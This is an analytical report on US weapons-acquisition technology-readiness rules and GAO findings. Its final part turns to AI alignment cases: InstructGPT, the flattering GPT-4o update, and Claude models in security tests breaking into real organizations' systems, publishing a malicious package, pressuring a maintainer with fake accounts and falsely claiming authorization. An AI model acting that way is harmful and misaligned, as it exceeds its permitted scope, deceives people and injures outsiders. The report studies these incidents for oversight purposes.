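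Level 7 would also have been harder to apply to every major program. A radar can be tested on a borrowed aircraft, but testing a ship's new power system may require something close to the finished ship. Congress could have made exceptions, as GAO does for satellites, but officials would then have had to decide which programs deserved them.

The statistical studies do not clearly favor either level, so level 6 was a defensible minimum. However, it lets a program start before its technology has been tested in real operating conditions.

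### From certifying to considering

The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, an annual defense policy law enacted in December 2024, made the biggest recent change by replacing the certification with a list of 15 factors. Under the U.S. Code, a program may not pass Milestone B until the approving official "confirms the following factors were considered." One factor is that the technology has been demonstrated in a relevant environment.

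Read literally, this would allow an official to consider whether a technology had been demonstrated, find that it had not, and approve the program anyway. Congress also removed the waiver, probably because an official who only has to consider something does not need an exemption. It removed the ban on delegating the certification as well.

Suppose the patrol drone from the earlier example reaches Milestone B with a sensor that has worked only as a level 5 breadboard. In 2010 the official could have refused approval, told the program to use another sensor, or issued a waiver and explained it to Congress. After a waiver, the program's budget documents would have carried a warning every year until the sensor was ready. Today the official could sign a record stating that the decision took the sensor's immaturity into account.

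The law still requires the official to ensure that there is enough information about the program to justify entering engineering and manufacturing development, and that there are sound plans for getting to production. The official must also send the defense committees a written record of the decision within 15 days and explain its basis if they ask. The risk assessment would have to name the drone's sensor, but the law does not require the department to send that assessment to Congress, so a committee that did not know about the sensor might not think to ask.

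The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 had much less effect on the rule. President Trump signed it on December 18, 2025, according to *FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (Wilson, 2025). Its only change to the rule, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Major defense acquisition programs* section, was to delete the factor concerning the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a group of senior officers that reviews what the services ask for. This left 14 factors, including the one on technology, which did not change.

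The 2026 act may have changed which programs the rule covers. Wilson says section 1804 changed the cost thresholds for major defense acquisition programs. The consulting firm HKA instead describes increases for "major systems", a category with lower thresholds. It reports that the development threshold rose from $115 million to $275 million and the procurement threshold from $540 million to $1.3 billion. If Wilson is right, some programs that the Milestone B rule would once have covered may now be too small for it.

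### The November 2025 strategy

A month before the 2026 act, the Defense Department, under its new name, the Department of War, published its *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, a plan for changing how it buys weapons. The strategy says acquisition executives "must rigorously apply" technology readiness assessments throughout development. The department promises more detailed plans for maturing technology and experiments on systems as close as possible to the real model. It also wants the assessments to reveal problems before anyone estimates a program's cost, which could make first estimates more realistic.

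The strategy calls for assessors to give each critical technology an integration readiness level as well as a technology readiness level. The integration level would measure how likely the parts are to work together. This could help with programs like the Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle, where GAO accepted the main technologies as mature but the complete vehicle kept failing.

However, the strategy treats immature technology as a risk for the program to manage, an approach GAO objected to in the Joint Strike Fighter program in 2001.

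Other parts of the strategy also work against the rule. The department wants to hold fewer milestone reviews and be more willing to accept risk, and it plans to reward managers whose risks turn out well. A manager may have moved to another job by the time an unproven technology fails, although the strategy also proposes keeping managers in their posts longer.

There is a reasonable case for starting a major program with unproven technology, but it assumes that doing so saves time. Most of the evidence so far, including the results of Katz and colleagues, links it with longer delays. The case for speed is that major programs now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, as GAO reported in July 2026. If an enemy fields a new missile next year, an imperfect defense in three years may be worth more than a reliable one in ten.

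### Whether more programs started with mature technology

GAO's figures on the share of programs that started with mature technology are a poor guide to the rule's effect. The share that started at readiness level 6 or higher rose from 23 percent in 2006 to 32 percent in 2007, but GAO counted all the programs it was following, and many of them had started before the 2003 policy. The share could rise because an older program that had started with immature technology left the group, even if new programs were starting with technology no more mature than before.

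By 2010 GAO was reporting continued improvement in how much programs knew about their technology, design and manufacturing at key decisions, though most still went ahead with less knowledge than GAO recommended. The improvement is consistent with the rule having helped, but the department had been moving in the same direction since 2001, so the law may only have reinforced a change already under way.

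Waivers are hard to count because the law required officials to report them to congressional committees but did not require a public total. A low number could mean either that programs had matured their technology or that officials had accepted generous ratings of its maturity and so had nothing to waive.

### Cost growth under different policies

The Institute for Defense Analyses has compared weapons that entered full development under different acquisition policies. McNicol and Tate measured growth in the average cost of buying each weapon, after adjusting for inflation and for changes in the number bought. This measure avoids the main problem in the study by Hans and colleagues, but it excludes development costs, where GAO in 2006 had found the largest gap between programs started with mature and immature technology.

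McNicol and Tate focused on programs that started when defense budgets were tight. Among 20 such programs from fiscal years 1964 to 1969, costs grew by an average of 85 percent. The average fell to 39 percent after Packard's reforms. Packard had also discouraged fixed-price contracts for risky development, but that does not fully explain the drop. Costs grew by an average of 131 percent in the five 1960s programs that had used such contracts, but they still grew by 70 percent in the other 15.

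Most of the difference came from a few programs with extreme cost growth. Costs grew by at least 143 percent in 4 of the 20 programs from the 1960s and in 1 of the 76 that started under tight budgets between 1970 and 1993. They grew that much in 7 of the 27 programs from 1994 to 2000, when the Pentagon's central office relaxed its oversight. Without these extreme cases, programs from 1994 to 2000 had lower average cost growth than those from the 1960s and 1970s.

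Strict reviews may therefore prevent the worst starts but do little for ordinary programs. This is plausible because a reviewer is more likely to notice a satellite that depends on an untested sensor than a helicopter whose budget is 20 percent too low. But McNicol and Tate chose the 143 percent cutoff partly because it proved useful. When they counted programs above 50 or 100 percent instead, they found no significant differences between periods, so the result needs confirmation on other data.

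It also provides little evidence about the technology rule itself, because Packard changed contracts, reviews and the order of decisions at the same time. The comparison of tight-budget programs ends in 2002, before the 2003 policy and the 2006 law.

McNicol studied 151 programs from 1970 to 2007 and found that policy changes had no substantial or consistent effect on unit cost growth, while budgets had a large effect. A technology rule will not stop sponsors from promising low costs when funds are scarce.

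These studies could easily have missed a useful effect, because cost growth varies so much from one program to another. Among the tight-budget programs, it had a standard deviation of about 85 percentage points. Suppose a new rule reduced average growth by 30 points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this with a conventional test, researchers would need the following number of programs both before and after the change:

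2 × (2.8 × 85.4 ÷ 30)² ≈ 127.

The 151 programs in McNicol's study started at about four a year, so collecting 127 new ones would take more than 30 years. Adjusting for budgets and other known influences would reduce the number of programs needed, but probably not enough to give a quick answer.

Ritschel, Lucas and colleagues (2019) tested the 2009 act directly, using major Air Force programs. They found some improvement in limited areas, but most of their models showed either no significant effect on overruns or larger overruns after the act. Defense budgets began to shrink soon after 2009, which may have hidden a benefit. The result is still discouraging because independent cost estimates should have reduced measured growth even if the technology rule had no effect.

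McNicol (2022), in *Root Causes of Cost Growth in Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, finds good reason to believe that cost growth has persisted through half a century of policy changes. Growth might have been worse without those changes. But the evidence that requiring mature technology reduces cost growth comes from comparing programs that met the standard with programs that did not, and nobody has shown that making the standard compulsory produced the same benefit.

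### Generous grades and short lists

A rule might achieve less than the comparisons suggest, partly because it changes how the grades are used. When GAO collected grades for research, a program manager lost little by admitting that the radar was at level 5. Once level 6 became a condition of approval, the same admission could delay the program by a year. The manager could spend that year testing the radar or argue that an earlier laboratory test had been realistic enough.

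The grading method can determine whether a technology passes. When the department regraded the Joint Strike Fighter's critical technologies without counting integration risk, six that had failed at level 6 passed without any new tests. The department may have believed that integration belonged in the next phase.

A program can also understate its risk by leaving a difficult technology off the critical list. GAO found in 2017 that the Navy had done this in its readiness assessment for the Columbia-class submarine, which will carry nuclear missiles. The omitted technologies included the electrical power system and the propulsor, which drives the submarine through the water. Both needed more development and testing, yet the program had passed Milestone B that January.

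The Navy may have left these technologies out by mistake rather than to get approval. Engineers who have built submarine power systems for decades may not think of the next one as new, a mistake GAO's guide warns about. Either way, the omission has the same effect on the rule.

Independent assessment is the obvious remedy for both problems, provided that the assessors can disagree with the program without suffering for it. The 2025 strategy may weaken that independence, because the U.S. Department of War plans to have program leaders supervise and rate the technical experts who support them. This should make the experts quicker to help, but an engineer might hesitate to put a radar at level 5 if the person who writes the engineer's performance review needs it to be at level 6. The Secretary's separate risk assessment could catch an overly generous rating, although the people who prepare it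 may depend on the same engineers for information.

A service can also avoid the Milestone B rule by starting the weapon on the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route outside the rules for major programs.

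## Rapid-acquisition programs since 2018

The middle tier of acquisition gives some idea of what happens when programs do not have to show that their technology is ready. Programs on its rapid prototyping path build and demonstrate a prototype, while those on its rapid fielding path put a largely finished design into production. Either path should take no more than five years.

Federal law excludes rapid-acquisition programs from the definition of a major program, however much they cost. In July 2026 GAO reviewed 23 current programs on which the Defense Department plans to spend at least $49 billion. Fourteen of them were expensive enough that they would otherwise have qualified as major programs.

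### The five-year limit

Defense Department policy reserves the middle tier pathway for capabilities mature enough to be prototyped or fielded within five years, and excludes programs that focus mainly on developing technology. But it lets programs use the pathway to mature a capability faster before moving to another pathway. GAO calls this language imprecise because it does not require programs to start with mature technology.

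Five years is often too little time to finish a radar that starts at readiness level 4. GAO has found that gaining a single level can take several years, and that progress gets harder as a technology approaches maturity. If each step took two years, the radar would need six years to reach level 7, not counting the time to fit it into the weapon. At the start of the program, though, a manager could argue that five years is enough, and nobody could prove otherwise.

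For programs that joined before December 30, 2019, the five-year limit generally runs from the date when the department first committed money. The Army's XM30 combat vehicle joined in 2018 but received its first funds in 2021, which gave it about three extra years.

A program can also follow a rapid prototyping effort with a rapid fielding effort. The Air Force developed new sensors for the F-22 fighter under a rapid prototyping effort, which ended with too little flight-test data to support a normal production decision. It then began a rapid fielding effort, which let it buy hardware for 30 sets of sensors while testing continued. Program officials acknowledged that the tests might force changes to the hardware, but said the need was urgent.

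### Readiness at entry

GAO found that 18 of 40 programs (45 percent) entered the middle tier with immature technologies between 2018 and 2025, and some of those technologies were only at level 3 or 4. GAO counts level 6 as immature, so a few of the 18 may have met the law's standard for major programs. Most probably did not, because GAO also reports that the programs it reviewed generally start with critical technologies at around level 5 or lower.

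The middle-tier record is not obviously worse than that of major programs, 90 percent of which had started with immature technology in GAO's 2006 figures. But the middle-tier figure may understate how many programs started with immature technology, because 11 programs named no critical technologies at the start and so had no immature ones to report. If these 11 are among the 40 and none was counted as having immature technology, only 11 others, or 28 percent of the 40, could have started with technology known to be mature.

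Programs that started with immature technology have made slow progress. Of the eight GAO followed that are still in the middle tier, seven still have immature technology. In 2025 GAO found that none of seven former middle-tier programs that began with immature technology was ready for production or fielding when its middle-tier effort ended.

The Army's replacement for the Stinger, a short-range anti-aircraft missile, has a tight schedule. None of its critical technologies is fully mature. The program office expects all of them to be ready by the last quarter of fiscal 2028, but plans to start production two quarters before then. It also found some technologies to be less mature than the two competing contractors had reported, possibly because the contractors interpreted the maturity levels more generously.

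### The F-15EX and the hypersonic missiles

GAO cites the F-15EX fighter as its example of a good start. The program entered the rapid fielding path with its critical technologies at technology readiness level 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years.

GAO found that two programs developing hypersonic missiles, which are designed to travel at more than five times the speed of sound, began with immature technologies. Both have taken at least a year longer than planned to move to their next stage.

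The Air Force is developing the Hypersonic Attack Cruise Missile for a fighter to carry. A rocket accelerates the missile, and then a scramjet, an engine that burns fuel in a supersonic stream of air, takes over. To stay within its five-year limit, the program cut its planned flight tests from seven to five. Officials told GAO that the schedule still had effectively no slack, so one serious test failure would probably prevent the program from completing all five.

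The program also tested parts while engineers were still completing the design, so a failed part could force a redesign. The Air Force plans to order more missiles before flight tests have demonstrated everything the weapon is supposed to do. The five-year limit was meant to encourage programs to choose technology that was nearly ready, but it seems to have encouraged this program to test less.

The second missile, the Navy's Conventional Prompt Strike, received a one-year extension because of testing problems. In April 2025 it completed a full flight from the kind of launcher that ships will use, the main aim of its prototyping effort. The Navy expects to fire it from a Zumwalt-class destroyer in 2027, about two years later than it once planned.

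The Army uses the same missile in its ground-launched Long Range Hypersonic Weapon. As of January 2026, officials expected to field the first battery more than two years after the original goal. After flight tests exposed problems, the Army and Navy stopped production until the missile passed a test, and the pause created a bottleneck.

Manufacturing also caused problems. *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that GAO linked the second battery's delay to missing, inconsistent and unclear work standards for building the missiles. This failure falls under GAO's third knowledge point, production, and could have happened even if every technology had been at level 7 from the start. Immature technology probably explains the failed tests better than it explains the slow production line.

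### The B-52 engines and the XM30

The Air Force wants to replace the engines of its B-52 bombers with military versions of commercial ones. The program began in the middle tier, where it produced a virtual prototype, and moved to the major-program route in December 2023. Development was then scheduled to start in the third quarter of 2026, nearly two years late, and delivering a first capability was expected to take another seven years. That would make 14 years from start to first use, longer than the average of just over 12 years for major programs.

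Program officials told GAO that a serious problem with the engine inlet, a slow choice of engine supplier and limited funds had delayed the bomber's critical design review by three years. Design tests had shown that the inlet, the opening that feeds air to the engine, was delivering air unevenly, which affected the engine's performance. Engineers redesigned the inlet and solved the problem in June 2025. By October the program had demonstrated its technical maturity, but the Air Force was still studying whether the modified bomber was worth the money.

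The inlet problem resembles the trouble with the Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle because the difficulty was in combining a proven engine with a particular vehicle. But the B-52 program found the fault before modifying any aircraft, as GAO has always wanted programs to do.

The 14 years also include work that most major programs do before GAO starts counting. GAO generally measures a major program from the start of development, but it measures a program that began in the middle tier from the start of that earlier effort. The B-52 engines would take about seven years if measured from the start of development. Comparing 14 years with 12 therefore exaggerates how slow the program is, though the middle tier may not have made it any faster.

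The Army did not name the critical technologies for the XM30, which will replace its Bradley infantry vehicle, until about seven years after the program joined the middle tier. It then listed 16, and two of them, a high-voltage battery and a combined starter motor and generator, were immature. The contractors planned to test both toward the end of fiscal 2026.

Fourteen of the 16 technologies were mature, a fairly good result, so a program that fails to name its critical technologies does not necessarily have immature ones. But the Army learned about the battery late, at about the time the program completed its critical design review, so a battery that turns out too large or too hot could now force changes to a finished design. If the Army had named the battery as a critical technology in 2018, it could have paid for tests before the contractors designed a vehicle around it.

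### Whether the comparison is fair

The F-15EX is a new version of a fighter the Air Force has flown since the 1970s, while the hypersonic missiles had no comparable predecessor in American service. The F-15EX would probably have reached production sooner than the missiles under any set of rules, because its engineers already knew the airframe and had less to invent. GAO's averages from the 2000s had the same problem, since they also compared programs that differed in how much engineers had to invent.

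The F-15EX also took a different path, rapid fielding, which is meant to end in production. A prototyping effort can instead end by handing its prototype to another program for further development, which helps explain why fewer prototyping efforts end with a weapon ready to build. The choice of path cannot be the whole explanation, however, because GAO found that only one of the four programs that entered through rapid fielding since 2018 had fully moved into production.

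Some programs used the middle tier specifically to mature technology. The stated aim of the Space Force's Protected Tactical SATCOM prototypes, satellites designed to resist jamming, was to mature five critical technologies. GAO reported that the program achieved this aim, though it was slow to put a capability into use. The Space Force now plans to launch the two prototypes in fiscal 2027, about a year late, and to use them for early operations.

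Starting from an existing product does not guarantee a smooth program either. The B-52 is also getting a new radar, under a separate major program that chose a design already used on some fighters. In May 2025 the Air Force reported that the program's unit cost had risen by more than 15 percent, and production was due to begin nearly 31 months late. Officials blamed long waits for radars, late laboratory equipment and an underestimate of how hard the installation would be, problems that would not have shown up in the radar's readiness level.

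The E-7A is a radar aircraft that the Air Force is adapting from the version Britain uses. It was five and a half months late in January 2026, but largely because the Defense Department had tried to cancel it and paused work. Congress then barred the department from using its funds to end the program.

A better test would compare programs of similar ambition on the same acquisition path, some with technology at readiness level 7 and others at level 4. The middle tier has probably produced too few programs for that comparison. Its record still shows that a deadline is a poor substitute for a readiness requirement. Many programs began with technology that could not be ready within the five-year limit, and then extended the effort, cut tests or started another effort.

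### From checkpoints to iterative development

Since 2022 GAO has changed its model of a well-run program from the sequence of three knowledge points to iterative development, in which a team repeats short cycles of designing, testing and revising. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), a June report to a House subcommittee, summarizes the newer model.

A company that works this way begins with a broad need instead of a detailed list of requirements. It looks for a minimum viable product, the smallest set of features that customers would find useful. Engineers test designs on computer models and physical prototypes, and users try them. At least every six months, managers reconsider what users need, what the product should include, what it is worth to the company and when it should be ready. They hold back the largest sums until tests confirm the design of the minimum viable product.

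If a technology is not ready, the company removes it from the product and develops it separately. Suppose the patrol drone from the earlier example needs a new sensor that is still at level 5. Under the iterative approach, the first drones would go into service with an existing camera while a separate team worked on the sensor. A later version of the drone would carry the sensor if it succeeded, and the military would still have the first drones if it failed.

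Adding the sensor later works only if it fits the drone. A sensor that needs twice the power of the camera could require a new generator and perhaps a new wing. GAO also recommends modular designs with standard connections, so engineers can replace one part without redesigning the rest. A modular drone may be somewhat heavier or more expensive at first because its designers must leave room for equipment that does not exist yet.

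Regular contact with users addresses a problem that readiness levels can miss, which is that soldiers may not want to wear a device even if it works in the field. The Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System was a headset meant to show soldiers digital information in combat. GAO reported that the Army built nearly 10,000 units of the first two versions and that most will go into storage. Soldiers had criticized the first version during operational testing, and the Army did not operationally test the second. Users said the headset was less useful than their older equipment.

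### What remains of the 1999 advice

GAO's central idea has not changed. It says leading companies include only technologies that will be mature, for example at technology readiness level 7, by the time product development begins. It wants the military to develop immature technology separately and managers to be free to leave it out.

Even the practice of adding technology later is older than the new vocabulary, as the Virginia-class torpedo ejection system and the F-16 show.

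GAO now favors a model in which requirements change as engineers learn what works, and managers repeatedly ask whether the product is still worth the investment. It has dropped the idea that a program should settle its requirements, cost and schedule at the start and then measure progress against them. The Comanche's manager had asked for the kind of flexibility the newer model allows but was refused.

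It also makes overruns harder to define. Suppose the drone program delivers its first version for $2 billion, then spends $600 million on a second version with the new sensor. Cost growth is 30 percent if the sensor was part of the original plan, but zero if the second version counts as a new product. A service could use this ambiguity to hide an overrun, so Congress would need another fixed measure, such as the total cost of reaching a stated capability.

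The evidence for iterative development is also thinner than the evidence on mature technology. GAO drew the practices from 14 companies that it selected partly for their innovation, awards and financial stability, and it did not compare them with companies that used the same methods and failed. Few weapons programs can provide the missing evidence yet, as only 16 of 48 reported having, developing or planning a minimum viable product that met all of GAO's criteria.

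Some program offices say that developing in stages does not suit their weapon. Officials in charge of the B-52 engines told GAO that everything critical to flight has to work from the beginning, which is hard to dispute. The office developing the Stinger replacement similarly said that every function of a missile is essential. This is less convincing, because the Army is developing another missile, the Precision Strike Missile, in stages. Its first version entered production in July 2025, and later versions are to fly farther and carry more lethal payloads.

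Removing features late does not bring the same benefit as removing them early. The B-52 radar program dropped five of its 25 planned capabilities after costs rose, and the Air Force called what remained a minimum viable product. GAO disagreed, because the Air Force had already spent time and money on the features it dropped.

### The July 2026 recommendation

GAO made one recommendation in July 2026, that the Secretary of Defense change the policies for programs that aim to deliver quickly and combine several technologies. These programs would have to start "with only technologies considered mature" or develop the immature ones separately. The change would give the middle tier a readiness requirement, which it lacks.

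The recommendation does not settle the old argument over whether "mature" means technology readiness level 6 or 7. A program could also avoid the requirement by naming no critical technologies, as 11 have done, unless the new policy requires every program to list them and lets someone outside the program check the list.

The larger difficulty with banning immature technology from weapons programs is that, as GAO acknowledges, there has been no other way to make it ready for them to use. GAO described the same gap in 1999 and blamed it on a lack of laboratory funding. A January 2026 memorandum directed the department's chief technology officer to reorganize its innovation offices so that new technology reaches troops faster. But without enough money for realistic tests, a ban would mainly stop programs from starting.

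Wider reforms began in 2025, but GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, published on December 3, 2026, found that the services' plans did not fully adopt iterative development. The plans also did not fully empower managers of groups of related programs to trade one goal against another, partly because the services were hesitant to do so.

The department agreed with the July recommendation, which GAO lists as open, but may not act on it quickly. The department also accepted many of the recommendations on iterative development that GAO made between 2022 and 2024, and in June 2026 GAO reported that nearly all of them remained unimplemented.

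## Three cases of alignment methods put to use

AI developers have no equivalent of Milestone B and have mostly decided for themselves when an alignment method is ready. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, tried one method with customers for more than a year before making it standard. In 2025 it changed its training, released the resulting model after it scored well on tests, and withdrew it within days. In 2026, models made by its competitor Anthropic attacked real outside systems during security tests.

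### InstructGPT

OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned to predict the next words in text taken mostly from the internet. If someone asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might reply with a list of similar requests, because a web page containing that request could continue that way. InstructGPT was OpenAI's attempt to make the model do what people asked.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes the method. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same request, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict their rankings. Finally, OpenAI trained the language model by trial and error to give answers that the second model scored highly.

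Most of the requests came from customers using earlier versions of InstructGPT, so the tests were fairly realistic, although contractors judged most of the answers. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 about 85 percent of the time. In tasks such as summarizing, where an answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up in 21 percent of cases and GPT-3 in 41 percent. The training also made the model worse at some standard reading and translation tests, but the researchers reduced the damage by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training.

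OpenAI made its InstructGPT models the default for its customers in January 2022, after more than a year in beta. According to an index of models that OpenAI published later, the versions it offered at the time had learned only by imitating good answers, some written by people and some produced by a model and rated highly. The beta therefore didn't test the full method, which also includes training by trial and error. Customers first got a version trained that way in November 2022.

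When OpenAI made the switch, it knew that the models usually obeyed harmful instructions, accepted false assumptions in a question and sometimes hedged when the answer was simple. Another fault became clear later. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) found that large models tended to repeat a user's opinions back, and that training on human preferences did not stop this. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found similar behavior in five leading assistants, and also found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one.

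Both studies tested other models, so they are evidence of a weakness in the method, not of a failure in the InstructGPT beta. The weakness is hard to fix by repeating the training. Ouyang and colleagues reported that the trial-and-error stage took less than 2 percent of the computing GPT-3 needed. But another round would teach the same habit if the people ranking the answers still favored agreement.

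### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledged that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

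OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, separate scores for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. It combines these scores and adjusts the model to produce answers with higher totals. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes meant to make better use of fresher data and of what the model remembers about each user. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

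Suppose a user describes a poor business plan, and an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 90 percent of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 7.6 to 6.3. If it counts for 60 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.4.

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual tests of ability, behavior and safety, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Those with the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers who tried the model by hand said its behavior "felt" slightly off. They did not name flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about its tone and style.

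None of the tests that OpenAI required before a release measured flattery. Its staff had discussed the risk for some time, and it was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI had to choose between the good results and the testers' impressions. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial with real users was the most realistic of these tests, but it was badly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the training. If people approve of flattery, a model trained on their approval will flatter them more and do well in the trial, so a larger trial would only have measured that approval more precisely.

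By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, which reduced much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Restoring it presumably also removed the update's improvements.

The harm is harder to measure because the faulty version was in use for about five days, and its effects are difficult to separate from those of the versions before and after it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) tried to identify the harm after the journalist Kashmir Hill wrote about people whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them "spiraling." OpenAI did say that such chatbot behavior could raise safety concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behavior.

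OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to block releases over problems with a model's behavior, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also planned to let some users volunteer to try updates early, and to announce even small changes along with their known limitations. Of these changes, acting on testers' impressions would have mattered most in April, because those impressions were OpenAI's only warning.

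### Claude models in cybersecurity tests

Anthropic tests how dangerous its Claude models might be if a hacker used them by giving them "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic turns off the filters that normally block hacking, since they would stop the exercise.

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during such exercises. It had found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. In August it found a fourth, dating from January, among test runs that the first review had missed. In all four, the instructions said that the model had no internet access, but an error in an outside company's test environment had left the connection open. Anthropic's September assessment describes what followed:

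| Model | Other problem during the test | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | The command for giving up did not work | Took control of an outside machine and read one person's personal information |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A real company had almost the same name as the fictional target | Downloaded user records and, in one run, deleted an account |
| Internal research model | The practice target shut down after 24 hours | Broke into one outside organization's systems, then stopped on recognizing a real company |
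| Claude Mythos 5 | – | Published a malicious software package, then entered a security company's live database |

Fifteen outside systems installed the Mythos 5 package. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that install new software in isolation to check it. The hosting site removed the package within an hour.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a separate incident with Mythos 5. AISI detected unusual data transfers on July 28, according to its *Incident Report*. The model had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. A human rejected the code, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. AISI (2026) found no real-world harm but still considered the incident serious.

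Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). eWeek counts 10 such runs out of 122 across all the models tested.

### Faulty tests and faulty behavior

At first Anthropic described its own incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. The models had repeatedly written in their reasoning, the working notes they produce before acting, that the internet they could see was a simulation. In September Anthropic said it had relied too heavily on those statements. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue and had recklessly pursued their tasks.

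The test setup was still at fault. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. The instructions also did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

The setup explains some incidents more fully than others. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up eight times, but the command failed each time. The internal research model kept going after its target shut down. When researchers replayed that moment and gave it a clear way to quit without penalty, it always quit within four turns. Neither model was justified in attacking strangers, but a working way to quit might well have prevented both attacks.

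Opus 4.7 recognized that the company was real and assumed it had permission without checking. When researchers stopped the run at various points and asked, it claimed to be authorized 75 percent of the time. When they then asked who had authorized it, it always admitted that nobody had. In replays, it kept interacting with the real site about 69 percent of the time. This fell to 23 percent when the site displayed a notice forbidding access, and to zero when the researchers forbade it directly.

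Mythos 5 provides the strongest evidence of an alignment failure. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from its run separately, and the copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said so about 1 percent of the time. Researchers also replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package. When they gave it stronger evidence that the target was real, it wrote that the target might be real in about 88 percent of cases, up from 11 percent. It still went ahead about 45 percent of the time, roughly as often as before.

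The two kinds of failure are easier to tell apart in AISI's incident, because nobody had misconfigured the internet connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that AISI deliberately gave the model internet access. AISI wanted it to have the tools a real attacker would have. This was a risky way to run a test, and AISI has since changed it, but an open connection did not require the model to deceive a stranger.

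These conditions also limit what we can learn from the incidents about ordinary use. Someone using a public version of Claude would normally have the filters on and would rarely ask it to hack anything. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But the filters are separate from the alignment training, so this finding is little evidence of whether the training worked.

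### The AISI replay

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested whether Mythos 5 had attacked the maintainer because it sincerely believed the person was simulated. If so, telling it that the person was real should have stopped the attack.

A model can handle only a limited amount of text at once, so during long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 hints or statements that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another program made up the responses so that nothing reached the outside world.

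Mythos 5 kept attacking in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions, though it appeared to understand them. When the researchers gave the model the same summaries and asked it directly, about four additions were enough for it to say, more often than not, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task.

The model attacked much less often, in only 3 of 25 runs, when the researchers also added a section explicitly telling it not to. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent. Any attack after such an instruction is worrying, but the result suggests that the prohibition affected the model's behavior far more than learning that an attack would hurt someone.

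Anthropic got a somewhat different result in its own incident. When it inserted a line stating unambiguously that a system was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the package by the original route, although in 22 percent of runs it looked for a simulated way to publish it. The results may differ because Anthropic put its line immediately before the model's next action, whereas AISI put its additions in a summary that the model might act on many turns later.

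Another of Anthropic's experiments supports this explanation. A reminder to stay within the task made Mythos 5 stop immediately in 90 percent of replays when it came just before the next action, but in only 40 percent when it came three turns earlier. An instruction at the start of a task lasting thousands of turns may therefore have less effect than a short test would suggest.

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the model's arguments that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a person who uses such an assistant would have the same file. All the clearly invalid arguments they found favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the model to continue. If the model had simply been bad at weighing evidence,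 some of its mistakes should have favored the opposite conclusion.

They attribute this to the model reasoning toward whatever let it finish the task. They suspect that training had favored completing tasks too strongly, but they lacked the details of Anthropic's training needed to confirm it.

### Whether newer models behave better

Both organizations then tested a range of models in simulated exercises. AISI used 100 scenarios and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Anthropic counted any severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system.

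| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code (AISI) | Took a severely harmful action (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60 percent | 82 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 percent | 39 percent |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 percent | 31 percent |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 percent | 33 percent |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 32 percent | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7 percent | – |

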